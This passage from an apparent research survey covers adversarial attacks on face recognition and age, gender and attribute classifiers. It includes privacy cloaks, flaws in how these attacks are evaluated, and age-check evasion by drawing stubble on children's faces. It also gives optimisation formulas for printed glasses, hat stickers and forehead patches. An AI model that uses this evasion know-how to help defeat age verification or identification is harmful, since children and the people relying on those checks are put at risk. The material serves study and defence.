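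The evidence for noise in DiffPrivate is convincing. The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that BoundStyle succeeds purely through edits a person could name, because a smooth adversarial pattern need not depict anything and would also survive JPEG compression. The researchers rely on examples to support that claim. They extracted the five main directions in which BoundStyle had moved the codes and found that these looked like ageing, a change in lighting and nose shape, a younger appearance, a turn of the head, and a change in face width.

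### Which attributes break recognition most easily

In their experiment on invented faces, Pérez and colleagues gave each of the five attributes (pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses) its own direction i in the generator's code and an allowance ε_i, which they chose by eye. An attack had to satisfy

Σ (δ_i / ε_i)² ≤ 1

where δ_i is the movement in direction i. An attack that spends its full allowance on age therefore has nothing left for the other four.

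The attack targeted 5,000 invented people in a gallery of 100,000. ArcFace still identified 84.9% of them correctly, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%. Accuracy under attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 identities in the gallery to around 70% with a million.

To rank the attributes, the researchers measured what share of the total allowed change successful attacks used on each. Eyeglasses came first for all three recognisers. For ArcFace, pose, age, smile and gender followed in that order. For both versions of FaceNet, age came second, followed by pose, gender and smile, with no clear difference among those three. The generator adds, removes or recolours ordinary glasses, whereas physical attacks use specially printed frames.

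The allowances influence this ranking. For small changes, the best attack gives each attribute a share proportional to the square of its allowance times the square of the recogniser's sensitivity to it. Gender had an allowance of 0.2 and eyeglasses 0.5, so even if the recogniser were equally sensitive to both, gender's share would be only about a sixth of that for eyeglasses. Gender's low rank is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Smile had the largest allowance, 0.8, and still ranked near the bottom, which is much better evidence that recognisers cope well with smiles.

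Pérez and colleagues also calculated how much change each recogniser could provably withstand, and found very few guarantees within the allowances. They conclude that stronger attacks would fool the recognisers, which may well be true, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove that an attack exists.

### Cloaking one's own photos

Some people use these attacks to protect their privacy. Fawkes (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) and LowKey (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) alter a person's photos before the person posts them. If a company later scrapes the altered photos into its face recognition gallery, a new, unaltered photo of the person should fail to match them.

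LowKey repeatedly adjusts the photo x′ to increase the following score, given here in the one-recogniser version that Croft and colleagues used:

( ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(B(x′)))‖² ) / ‖f(A(x))‖ − γ · D(x, x′)

A detects, crops and aligns the face, f computes its embedding, B blurs the image slightly, and D estimates how different two images look to a person. The first term pushes the altered photo's embedding away from the original's. The second does the same for a blurred copy, so that the cloak still works after some smoothing. The last term, weighted by γ, penalises visible changes.

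Croft and colleagues tried the cloak on 3,000 photos of 300 people, using ArcFace both to build it and to test it. When the system used the same face detector as the cloak, the average similarity between a clean photo and its cloaked version was −0.58, lower than is normal for photos of two strangers. It rose to 0.39 with the OpenCV detector and 0.56 with Dlib. Although the similarity was higher with Dlib, the cloak succeeded more often with it, for 96% of photos compared with 66% with OpenCV, presumably because each detector had its own threshold and Dlib's was much higher.

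The cloak can also become less effective because its noise changes where the detector finds the face. In a further test, running the detector again after adding the noise shifted the detected region slightly, which raised the similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. Computing the noise using crops from several detectors made it more robust, and success with OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%.

Later advances in face recognition are a harder problem, because nobody can take back a photo that a company has already scraped. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey and found that a company can wait for a better recogniser, which will match the old cloaked photos, or train one on cloaked faces. A cloak therefore fails as soon as the company has one system that can match the cloaked photo. Semantic edits have the same problem.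 The recognisers that Shapira and colleagues hardened with StyleAT still matched many faces that DiffPrivate had altered.

### Scores from photos no deployed system would use

LowKey included alignment in the attack and tested it against other photos of the same person. Most later researchers did neither. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined the original evaluations of 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026, reading the released code where it existed. Seven evaluations, including DiffPrivate's, shrank the whole photo, background included, to the recogniser's input size. Four cropped the photo to the face detector's box, one did not document its procedure, and only that of TIP-IM, from 2021, aligned the face.

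Parlayıcı and colleagues know of no deployed system that works on whole photos. When they passed finished attack images through alignment, the common gradient attack lost 56% of its measured protection and their own smoother attack lost 7%. The 56% loss was partly due to how they had prepared the common attack. When they rebuilt it with the correct input format for each model, it lost 36%.

A further experiment tested the two features that helped the smoother attack, separately and together. With noise spread evenly over the photo, alignment reduced the attack's effectiveness by 21.7 percentage points. Concentrating the noise on the face cut this loss to 6.9 points, and using a coarser grid for the noise (64 by 64 instead of 256 by 256) cut it to 9.8. Doing both cut it to 4.2. The average noise limit was the same throughout, but the concentrated noise could reach 32 levels at its peak and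 the even noise only 16, which may explain some of the benefit of concentrating it.

The losses were larger on three newer recognisers that nobody had used to build the attacks. The common attack lost 90% to 98% of its measured protection, and the smoother one lost 20% to 69%. On two of the three recognisers, the common attack ended up protecting fewer than one photo in a hundred.

Whole-photo scoring can also understate how well a method works. TIP-IM computes its noise on the aligned face and pastes the result back into the photo. It succeeded for 17.8% of photos when the recogniser received the whole picture and 42.9% after alignment. The usual whole-photo test ranked it last of four attacks, 42 points behind the next one, but after alignment its score was within the range of the other three. Someone choosing a privacy tool from published rankings could easily have rejected it because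 of how it was tested.

### Why a difference in success rates hides the effect

A success rate counts the photos on one side of a threshold, regardless of how far they are from it. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and alignment raises the similarity of every altered photo by 0.04. A photo that scored 0.50 still matches, and one that scored 0.05 still evades recognition. Only photos that started between 0.16 and 0.20 go from evading recognition to matching. The measured loss therefore depends on how many photos started in that range, although alignment affected all of them equally.

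Parlayıcı and colleagues demonstrated this by running the common attack on 300 photos at six budgets:

| Budget ε (out of 255) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on whole photos | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Points lost to alignment | 2.7 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Average rise in similarity | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

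Across the budgets, the loss in points varies by a factor of 8.2, while the rise in similarity varies by a factor of only 1.34. At a budget of 8 the attack rarely succeeds, so its success rate has little room to fall, and at 32 most photos evade recognition by a wide margin. The loss varies even more as a share of the original success, falling from 82% at the smallest budget to 5% at the largest. The headline figures of 56% and 7% therefore apply only to the budgets at which the researchers measured them.

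They propose reporting the change in similarity itself. For an altered photo, let the margin be m = τ − cos, where τ is the threshold and cos the similarity to the person's clean photo. Dodging succeeds when m is positive. Between whole-photo scoring ("whole") and realistic scoring ("aligned"), the margin changes by

Δm = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (cos_aligned − cos_whole)

An unaltered photo has a similarity of 1 to itself either way, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole, which has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting that leaves

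Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned

and the thresholds have disappeared. A negative value means that the usual test overstated the protection. Someone who rejects the researchers' choice of thresholds still has to explain this number.

By this measure, the reported problem is 2.2 times larger on the newer recognisers for the common attack and 10.7 times larger for the smoother one. The second ratio is inflated because the result for one of the four older recognisers, MobileFace, went in the opposite direction from the other three and nearly cancelled them in the average. Without MobileFace, the ratios are about 1.8 and 2.3, so the effect is still larger on the newer recognisers. Δcos also doesn't measure how safe a user is, because the same rise in similarity may produce a match on one system and make no difference on another.

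### Inherited thresholds

Ten of the 13 methods used the same four copied thresholds, one for each of four standard recognisers. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the numbers to code from July 2021 and found them in seven later programs, identical to six decimal places. No paper in the chain explains how they were calculated.

The thresholds give false-accept rates of 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces, close to the intended 1%, and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photos. Whole photos of two strangers often share a similar background and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike, so the threshold has to be higher. MobileFace needs a threshold of 0.402 for whole photos and 0.288 for aligned faces, compared with the inherited value of 0.302. With the three newer recognisers, thresholds calibrated on aligned faces accept 2.6% to 8.9% of strangers when photos are cropped to the detector's box, which is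 more than on whole photos. The researchers had expected box crops to fall between whole photos and aligned faces.

Correcting the thresholds had opposite effects on the dodging and impersonation results. For dodging by the common attack, the correction increased the measured drop in success due to alignment from 19.3 to 30.5 points. For DiffAM, an impersonation attack that adds make-up, it lowered the success rate from 31.6% to 14.7%, much as it had for AMT-GAN. With the correct thresholds, alignment had no detectable effect on AMT-GAN's results. The objection to whole-photo scoring therefore applies to dodging, while errors in published impersonation rates come mainly from the thresholds.

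These corrections apply to the researchers' own runs of the two methods, and their DiffAM runs fell well short of the published result. The original paper reports 75.8%, but the researchers measured 31.6% with the same inherited thresholds. They tried all five make-up styles listed with the code, which closed only 15% of the gap, and they leave the rest unexplained. Such gaps also occur between published papers. Two papers that tested AMT-GAN on the same photos with the same stated thresholds report results that differ by up to 23.7 points on a single recogniser.

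### Building the attack through alignment

An attacker can recover most of the loss by including face alignment in the attack's calculation, as LowKey did. Parlayıcı and colleagues kept the same attack method but used the aligned face in a random half of its steps and the whole photo in the rest. They also shifted the estimated positions of the eyes, nose and mouth by a pixel or two at each step, because two face detectors rarely give exactly the same positions. About half of the smoother attack's improvement came from optimising it on faces of different sizes, and the other half required knowing the alignment template.

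The gains carried over to the three newer recognisers and to two commercial face-comparison services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. For the services, the whole-photo column shows a laboratory recogniser's predictions for the same images.

| System | Attack | Whole photo | Realistic input | Realistic input, built through alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Common | 31.1% | 0.6% | 38.6% |
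| ResNet-50 | Smoother | 69.0% | 25.8% | 81.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | Common | 58.9% | 5.9% | 62.2% |
| MobileFaceNet | Smoother | 91.3% | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-100 | Common | 32.6% | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-100 | Smoother | 66.2% | 20.5% | 78.4% |
| Face++ | Common | 72.0% | 13.1% | 56.6% |
| Face++ | Smoother | 100.0% | 61.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Common | 72.0% | 8.0% | 54.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | Smoother | 100.0% | 18.0% | 74.0% |

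For Face++, the laboratory test with alignment predicted 13.0% and 72.0% for the two original attacks, far closer to the actual results than the whole-photo test. Its prediction for Rekognition was too optimistic, especially for the smoother attack. Alignment is not the only reason that the commercial results differ from the laboratory's, because the commercial tests used only about 100 photos each and both services run recognisers that were not used to develop the attack. The improvement in the last column is stronger evidence, because it compares two versions of the attack on the same photos and service.

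The result for Rekognition also depends heavily on the threshold. The table uses a score of 80, which Amazon documents as a match. None of 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10, so any threshold from 10 to 90 meets a false-accept rate of 1%. The success rate of the improved common attack varies from 9% to 65% across those thresholds.

### The limits of tests on image files

All of these attackers submit their image files directly to the software. That is realistic for a photo on social media or an identity check that accepts uploads, and Shapira and colleagues restrict their claims about BoundStyle to such cases. At a live camera, the lens, lighting and angle change the picture before it reaches the recogniser. A half-pixel shift badly weakened the common attack, and a person walking past a camera moves much further than that.

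Shapira and colleagues suggest that their success rates are an upper bound for physical attacks, since make-up or a turn of the head could in principle reproduce some of the edits. At best, this bound applies to physical attacks that make the same edits. A person can turn their head but cannot narrow their face by the calculated amount, and a mask or a hat can alter a face far more than a small change to a code does. Tests on image files do not show whether a wearable version would succeed more or less often.

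The tests also use single photos, whereas a surveillance camera may record someone for several seconds. A dodger whose altered face fails to match in 90% of frames could still set off an alert in one of the others. If the frames were independent, the chance of avoiding a match in all of 20 frames would be about 12%. Real frames of the same face resemble each other, so the true chance could be much higher, and measuring it requires video.

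Parlayıcı and colleagues also did not search a gallery of many people, so an investigator who ran such a search with a photo that counts as a successful attack in their experiments could still find the right person at the top of the candidate list.

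## Computer experiments on age, gender and other attribute classifiers

An attribute classifier doesn't compare a face with an enrolled one, so an attacker only has to move one output across one boundary. For a yes-or-no label such as "smiling", the output is often a single score whose sign decides the answer. The eye-closure classifiers in driver monitoring systems are open to the same kind of attack. Age checks also have a boundary, such as a site's minimum age of 13, which turns each estimated age into a yes or a no.

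### Flipping one label

Much of the early evidence comes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photos with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, trained a separate network for each label. Training pushed each network's score f(x) towards +1 if the attribute was present and −1 if it was absent, and a score above 0 counted as a yes. On new photos the networks got 9.2% of the labels wrong, compared with 20.0% for always giving the more common answer.

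Their attack, the fast flipping attribute method, calculates how the score responds to each pixel value and moves the image in the direction that takes the score towards zero. For a single network, the version that Rozsa, Günther and colleagues published in *Facial Attributes* (2018) amounts to

x′ = x − w · f(x) · ∇ₓf(x)

where ∇ₓf(x) holds the slope of the score for each pixel value and w sets the size of the change. Multiplying by f(x) gives the change the right direction whether the score starts above or below zero, so the attacker does not need to know the correct label. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, it moves a pixel further the more that pixel affects the score.

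The attack then searches for the smallest w that changes the classifier's output. It doubles the step until the output flips, then repeatedly halves the last interval to find where the flip occurs. An iterative version, added in 2018, recalculates the slopes after every small step. Rozsa and colleagues counted a flip as adversarial only if the altered photo scored at least 0.95 on a measure of visual similarity, where identical photos score 1.

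The experiment used 1,000 photos, each with 40 labels. Of the 36,210 labels the networks got right, the basic attack flipped 36.6% and its iterative version flipped 59.7%. The fast gradient sign method flipped 23.0%, and its iterative version flipped 40.5%.

Small changes flipped "big nose" and "young" for most photos but never flipped "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace". The 2018 tests suggest that how easily a label flips depends heavily on the network. Rozsa and colleagues also attacked MOON, a single network that predicts all 40 labels, and could flip almost every attribute. The iterative attack succeeded on 73.8% of MOON's correct labels, although MOON was slightly more accurate than the separate networks. Training the separate networks with a different loss function also made them easier to attack, raising the success rate from 59.7% to 78.4%.

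### Labels that flip together

An attack on one label can also change labels the attacker did not target. Rozsa and colleagues altered photos to flip the "goatee" label on its own network, then gave them to the networks for other labels. The "no beard" label also flipped for 26% of the photos. Most other pairs of labels hardly affected each other.

The links between labels were stronger in MOON, which uses one set of internal features for all of them. Attacks on "goatee", "mustache" and "sideburns" flipped "no beard" more than 70% of the time, but attacks on "no beard" did not have the same effect on those three labels. In more than half of cases, attacks on "chubby", "double chin", "receding hairline", "blurry" or "young" also flipped "attractive", a label that records the annotators' taste. MOON had evidently learned which labels tend to occur together in CelebA. This can help an attacker,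 because beard labels that all change together remain consistent, and a check for contradictions between labels would miss the attack.

### Errors that a tiny change corrects

Rozsa and colleagues also ran the attack on the 3,790 labels that the separate networks had got wrong. In nearly 73% of these cases, a calculated change too small to notice corrected the label. For MOON, the share was about 95%. The researchers call such photos "natural adversarial" images because they behave like adversarial examples even though nobody altered them.

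These wrong answers were easier to flip than the correct ones. One likely reason is that all 1,000 photos came from the training set, so training had pulled their scores towards the correct side and left many of the remaining errors close to the boundary. The share could differ for new photos.

Longer training did not remove the problem. After two passes through the training data, the networks had 2,918 natural adversarial cases, and 1,639 of these remained when training finished. The number of correct labels that the attack could flip fell only from 13,621 to 13,268.

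### Drawing a beard on a child

A child trying to pass an age check is more likely to have make-up than access to a network's gradients. Young people interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) mentioned someone who had worn a Santa beard. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) digitally simulated four simple changes in appearance: beard stubble, a moustache, lipstick and eye make-up. A program located the features of each face and drew the change in the matching place. The study used the same changes for every model and did not optimise them against any.

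The researchers used children's faces from three collections, UTKFace, Adience and FairFace, and set the age limit at 13. The UTKFace children were 6 to 12 years old and the FairFace children 3 to 9. Adience records only age ranges, and the researchers counted its 8-to-13 range as underage, so a few of those children may have been old enough to pass.

Before any change, the seven models correctly rejected 87.9% of the children on average. Stubble lowered this to 71.2% and lipstick to 80.7%. Eye make-up lowered it only to 86.8%, and the moustache left it at 87.9%.

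The flip rate counts only children whom a model had rejected correctly and then accepted after the change. It was 20.8% for stubble, more than the fall in correct rejections suggests, partly because the stubble also made models reject some children they had previously accepted. These are the flip rates for each model, averaged over the three collections:

| Model | Type | Average age error, unaltered faces | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye make-up | Moustache |
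|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Vision | 3.4 years | 19.0% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| MiVOLO | Vision | 5.1 years | 55.0% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| ViT-Age | Vision | 3.3 years | 23.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| SigLIP2 | Vision-language | 7.3 years | 16.2% | 28.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | Vision-language | 9.0 years | 18.0% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Multimodal | 4.4 years | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
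| LLaVA-1.6 | Multimodal | 3.2 years | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The vision models estimate age from the picture alone. The vision-language models come from networks trained to match pictures with captions, and the multimodal models answer a written question about the picture. Stubble had the most effect on the vision models and lipstick on the vision-language models, while the multimodal models were affected least. The test included only two or three models of each type, so these differences may come from the individual models and their training data rather than their type. MiVOLO was the most vulnerable to stubble, with a flip rate of 61.4% on the FairFace photos, where no child was older than nine. It normally uses the body as well as the face, but the test gave it only faces.

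Accuracy on unaltered faces predicted robustness poorly. ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 had almost the same average error, but stubble flipped about eight times as many of ViT-Age's decisions as of LLaVA-1.6's.

As with match thresholds, the flip rate depends on how close each face was to the boundary to begin with, so the change in estimated age shows the effect more directly. Stubble added 2.9 years on average, and between 6.8 and 8.6 years for MiVOLO. Lipstick added 1.6 years on average, but eye make-up slightly lowered several models' estimates.

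Sarridis and colleagues also used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 to make more realistic versions. The flip rate rose from 20.8% to 36.3% for beards and from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches, but fell slightly for lipstick, from 9.9% to 8.8%. A generator can alter other parts of the face when it adds a beard, so the simple drawings are a cleaner test of the beard's effect.

### Who is most affected

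Sarridis and colleagues compared groups of children in the FairFace photos. Stubble flipped 24.0% of correct decisions for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, compared with 17.7% for White and 13.9% for East Asian children. The rate for lipstick was highest for Black children, at 11.4%, and lowest for East Asian children, at 6.1%.

Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes, but the gap was very small for some. The rates were 4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys with eye make-up, 10.2% and 7.8% with lipstick, and 2.0% and 1.9% with the moustache. The researchers give no margins of error for these groups. A higher flip rate could come from a stronger reaction to the make-up or from a higher estimated age before it was applied, and the researchers don't separate the two.

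### A shortcut instead of calculated noise

Facial hair is a useful clue to age because adult men can have it and young children cannot. Ordinary training photos show many bearded adults and practically no bearded eight-year-olds, so a model can rely on the beard without making a mistake in training. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut, and it stops working when someone alters it without changing the person's age.

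Facial hair has a real connection with adulthood, but other shortcuts come from accidental patterns in the training data. Sarridis and colleagues give the example of CelebA, where blond hair is much more common among the women than the men, so a gender classifier trained on those photos can learn to use hair colour.

Exploiting a shortcut is a semantic attack, but it needs no gradient, substitute model or separate calculation for each photo. One drawing can work on many models because they have learned the same clue from similar photos. A drawn beard should also survive the resampling in face alignment that destroys fine noise, because it covers a large part of the face. But the attacker has little control over the result. The moustache had almost no effect on average, and it lowered MiVOLO's estimates on two of the three collections.

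Calculated noise does not have to resemble anything, and an attacker can adjust it until a particular model gives a particular answer, so removing one shortcut does not protect a model against it. Unlike noise, realistic make-up may also make the child look older to people. Only a test with human viewers, such as Liao's age-group experiment, can show whether it does.

The researchers also tested whether training could weaken the shortcut. They kept each model's features and trained a small classifier on top of them to separate children from people old enough to pass. They added the drawings to some of the training photos of children. They then measured how often the classifier correctly rejected children, using whichever of the four drawings gave the worst result.

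When drawings appeared in 1% of the children's photos, ordinary training gave MiVOLO a worst-case score of 59.2%. A method called BPA raised it to 93.0%. BPA sorts the training photos into clusters of similar faces and gives some clusters more weight, so the rare photos that contradict a shortcut have more influence. With the same 1% of altered photos, BPA's worst-case scores for the seven models ranged from 89.2% to 95.6%.

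These are large gains, but the test used the same four drawings as the training, so it does not show how well the models would handle a false wrinkle or a wig. The test also included only children, so a classifier could score better by rejecting more people of every age, and the researchers do not report how many adults the retrained models rejected. Bearded adults are an obvious group to check, since the training made the models rely less on beards as a sign of adulthood.

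### Hiding gender while keeping identity

Some researchers alter face photos to protect privacy. They aim to make software misjudge a person's gender while still matching the photo to that person. In 2017, Mirjalili and Ross published a method that computed the changes against one specific gender classifier, with little effect on match scores.

Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, then trained a network to alter any photo without consulting the classifier that would later judge it. They describe its goal as minimising

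J = λ_D · J_D + λ_G · J_G + λ_M · J_M

J_D measures how much the altered photo differs from the original, J_G is small when a gender classifier gives the wrong answer, and J_M is small when a face recogniser still matches the photo to the same person. The λ values weight the terms. The researchers first trained the network to reproduce photos, then refined it with the gender and matching terms.

The network blends each photo with an average male or female face. During training, the version blended with the average face of the person's own gender had to keep both the gender label and the identity, while the version blended with that of the opposite gender had to flip the label. The researchers found that without this pairing, the changes worked only against the gender classifier used in training.

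The opposite-gender versions were tested on commercial software that was not used in training. Genuine matches are the share of same-person pairs that the matcher accepts at a false-accept rate of 1%.

| Photo collection | Gender errors before | Gender errors after | Genuine matches before | Genuine matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCT | 5.1% | 25.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| LFW | 2.8% | 18.8% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
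| AR-face | 9.3% | 26.9% | 95.0% | 90.8% |

Gender errors rose far more than missed matches, so the gender classifier and the face matcher must rely on partly different details of the face. But the commercial gender classifier was still right at least 73% of the time, so the alteration gave weak protection. A free research program misjudged 72.5% of the altered LFW photos, which is also bad for privacy because anyone who knew about the alteration could reverse the program's answers and be right 72.5% of the time. For a label with two equally common values, an error rate of 50% gives the best protection.

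Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018) wrote in *Gender Privacy* that nobody had yet shown that networks that alter photos to fool gender classifiers work across many unfamiliar classifiers. They therefore trained a group of networks to produce several altered versions of each photo, hoping that at least one would fool any given classifier. The person posting the photo still has to choose a version without knowing which classifier will process it.

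### How far gender and identity can be separated

A face recogniser never has to name anyone's gender, but its embeddings reveal it anyway. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, show why removing it completely is impossible if the embedding still identifies the person. Let R be the stored embedding, C the person's recorded gender, and H(C | R) the uncertainty about gender that remains for someone who has R. If R identifies the person with certainty, it also settles the gender on that person's record, so

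H(C | R) = 0.

Hiding gender completely would require H(C | R) = H(C), meaning that the embedding R reveals nothing about gender C. An embedding that identifies everyone perfectly can meet this condition only if everyone has the same gender. A realistic method can therefore hide gender only for people the attacker cannot already identify, and it loses some accuracy in doing so.

Gender is hard to remove from face embeddings, even those of strangers. In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) used the fact that faces a recogniser scores as similar usually have the same gender. They compared a protected embedding with a small set of gender-labelled embeddings protected in the same way, then looked at the genders of the closest matches. This recovered gender with up to about 90% accuracy from embeddings protected by two methods whose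 developers had reported results near chance. The weakness is hard to avoid because a protected embedding is useful for recognition only if similar faces stay close together.

Öztürk and colleagues tested their method against four types of classifier trained on protected embeddings, and used the result from the most successful one. With gender predictions limited to 52.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, the protected embeddings still produced 82.4% of genuine matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. Gender and identity can thus be separated enough to make a stranger's gender hard to predict, but the protection noticeably increases missed matches.

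### Multimodal models that judge faces

General-purpose multimodal models can now estimate age better than software built for the job. But in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) found that these models often recognise a celebrity and give a memorised age instead of estimating it from the photo. Google's Gemma 3 estimated Will Smith's age as 50 from a photo taken when he was 32, and heavy noise did not change the answer.

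Blur and noise changed the models' estimates less for celebrities they recognised than for other people, so tests on celebrity photos can make the models look more robust than they are. The models also sometimes mistook an unknown person for someone famous. Imgrund and colleagues reduced the problem by shifting the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows for unknown faces, which lowered the average age error by 10.8%.

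All the age estimators in this study failed against calculated noise with budgets below 1/255, which is less than one step on a pixel's scale. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving would round away any change of less than half a step and remove the smallest of these attacks. The attacks still show how sensitive the models are. MiVOLO and Qwen2.5-VL appear in both this study and that of Sarridis and colleagues. Qwen2.5-VL was among the models least affected by drawn-on stubble, but it was not comparably resistant to calculated noise.

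In *3D FaceShell*, Bondurant, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to make multimodal models misjudge the age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes of three-dimensional face avatars. They added 50,000 small, faint patches of colour close to the surface of each avatar. They then adjusted the patches using two image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for a multimodal model, to make the numbers for five views of the avatar similar to those for a generated face with different attributes.

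3D FaceShell raised the share of wrong answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 15.4% to 50.4% on 100 celebrity avatars. Two attacks designed for flat images raised it further, to 67.3% and 76.0%, but damaged the picture more. The faces they produced had average ArcFace similarities to the originals of 0.49 and 0.53, compared with 0.76 for 3D FaceShell. All three averages would pass City Sentinel's threshold of 0.35, but only 3D FaceShell's would pass Drishti's threshold of 0.72.

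Gemini is a closed commercial model, so its result is the best evidence that the attack transfers. The four open models in the study use encoders from the same two families as the attack, which makes them easier targets. On one of them, VideoLLaMA3, the attack produced the wrong gender for 64.1% of faces. Changing all the attributes together also worked better for most of them than changing one at a time, much as labels flipped together in MOON. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, but it refused to answer most questions about faces.

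Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, added calculated noise to photos to make multimodal models refuse questions about private matters. On everyday photos, the noise reduced the share of these questions that three models answered from 77–94% to 14–25%. The models still answered at least 88% of harmless questions, so the photos remained usable for tasks such as tagging. The method needs a model's gradients, which a person posting a photo would not have for a closed commercial service.

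## Experiments with real faces and cameras

An attacker facing a live camera can usually change only what is in front of the lens. They calculate an adversarial pattern on a computer, then reproduce it in paper, cloth, paint or light that the camera can record. Wang and colleagues collected 40 such attacks on face recognition, published between 2016 and 2024. Thirteen used stickers, six glasses, five masks, five make-up and one a hat. The other ten used visible, infrared or laser light.

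### What the camera changes

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and paper and silk hold ink differently. Once someone wears an adversarial pattern, it bends with the skin or cloth underneath, and its shape in the image changes as the head turns. Lamps and daylight shift its colours. The camera alters the image further when it adjusts exposure and colour balance, reduces noise and compresses the picture.

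A camera captures less detail of a face that is farther away. If an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels covers about 17 cm of a face, each pixel covers about 1.5 mm of skin, and finer detail cannot reach the recogniser. When the face is only 30 pixels wide in the camera frame, each pixel covers nearly 6 mm.

### Optimising over many conditions

The standard remedy is a method called expectation over transformation, which researchers also use to attack object recognition. Instead of optimising the pattern for one photo, the attacker simulates many versions of the scene, with different head angles, distances and lighting, and looks for a pattern that works well on average. For dodging, they look for the pattern p that minimises

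average over t of S( f(t(x, p)), e_self ) + λ · TV(p) + μ · NPS(p)

where t(x, p) is the photo x with the pattern added under one simulated set of conditions t. As before, f computes the embedding, S is the similarity and e_self is the attacker's enrolled embedding. For impersonation, the first term becomes 1 minus the similarity to the target's embedding. The weights λ and μ set the importance of the two penalties.

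The first penalty, total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Here pᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. The sum is zero over a flat area and large over a checkerboard of single pixels, which a printer and camera would blur to grey. The second penalty, the non-printability score (NPS), multiplies together each pixel's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any of them.

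Later researchers have simulated more of the process. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face's identity, describes a sticker attack called PadvFace that models colour errors, bending and lighting. Another, Face3DAdv, renders the whole face in three dimensions to vary the viewpoint. Simulation still prepares a pattern only for the conditions it includes, and a pattern that must work in many conditions is usually weaker in each one than a pattern made for that condition alone.

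### Printed glasses and a hat

Most later work on wearable attacks starts from *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used both penalties. They used the recogniser's internals to calculate patterns for eyeglass frames, then printed the frames to dodge recognition or impersonate someone else. In *ADVHAT* (2019), Komkov and Petiushko point out that this early work kept the lighting, head angle and background fixed and tested an earlier generation of recognisers. Wang and colleagues consider the frames ineffective against the best later models.

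Komkov and Petiushko attacked a stronger model, ArcFace, with a simpler object, a printed rectangular sticker on the front of a hat. They used the model's internals to design the sticker for dodging. They simulated bending the sticker into a parabola and tilting it, varying the settings slightly each time. They kept the smoothness penalty but dropped the printability penalty, which had made no difference.

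Komkov and Petiushko compared photos of ten people, aged 5 to 36, wearing the same hat with and without a sticker made for each person. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity to the person's reference photo by more than 0.5, and only one person still scored above 0.2. City Sentinel, which has a threshold of 0.35, would therefore have missed at least nine of the ten. The two smallest reductions were for children under ten, whose scores without the sticker were already lower.

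Komkov and Petiushko also photographed four of the ten people in 11 other combinations of pose and lighting. The attack still lowered the similarity, but it worked better when the head leaned forward, showing more of the sticker, than when it tilted back. The attack was also weaker against recognisers that had not been used to design it. Komkov and Petiushko did not test a plain or random sticker, so their results do not separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the forehead.

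### A forehead patch designed from scores

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a dodging patch without gradients, using only the similarity scores ArcFace returned for pairs of photos. Their program starts with a blank patch and tries adding soft grey blobs at random. It keeps whichever blob lowers the score most, then repeats, occasionally restarting from a blank patch. The paper's summary gives the number of queries as about 10,000, though a later passage mentions about 20,000.

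Sending 10,000 queries to the free version of Microsoft's face service would take more than eight hours at the limit the researchers give, 20 queries a minute. An attacker can avoid the limit by querying a model on their own computer, but could then also use its gradients. An attack that uses only scores is therefore most useful when the target itself returns scores. Otherwise, it matters more whether the patch works on a different model.

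The researchers first tested the patch digitally, alongside two simple alternatives. These are the success rates on LFW photos:

| Forehead covering | ArcFace (used for the design) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
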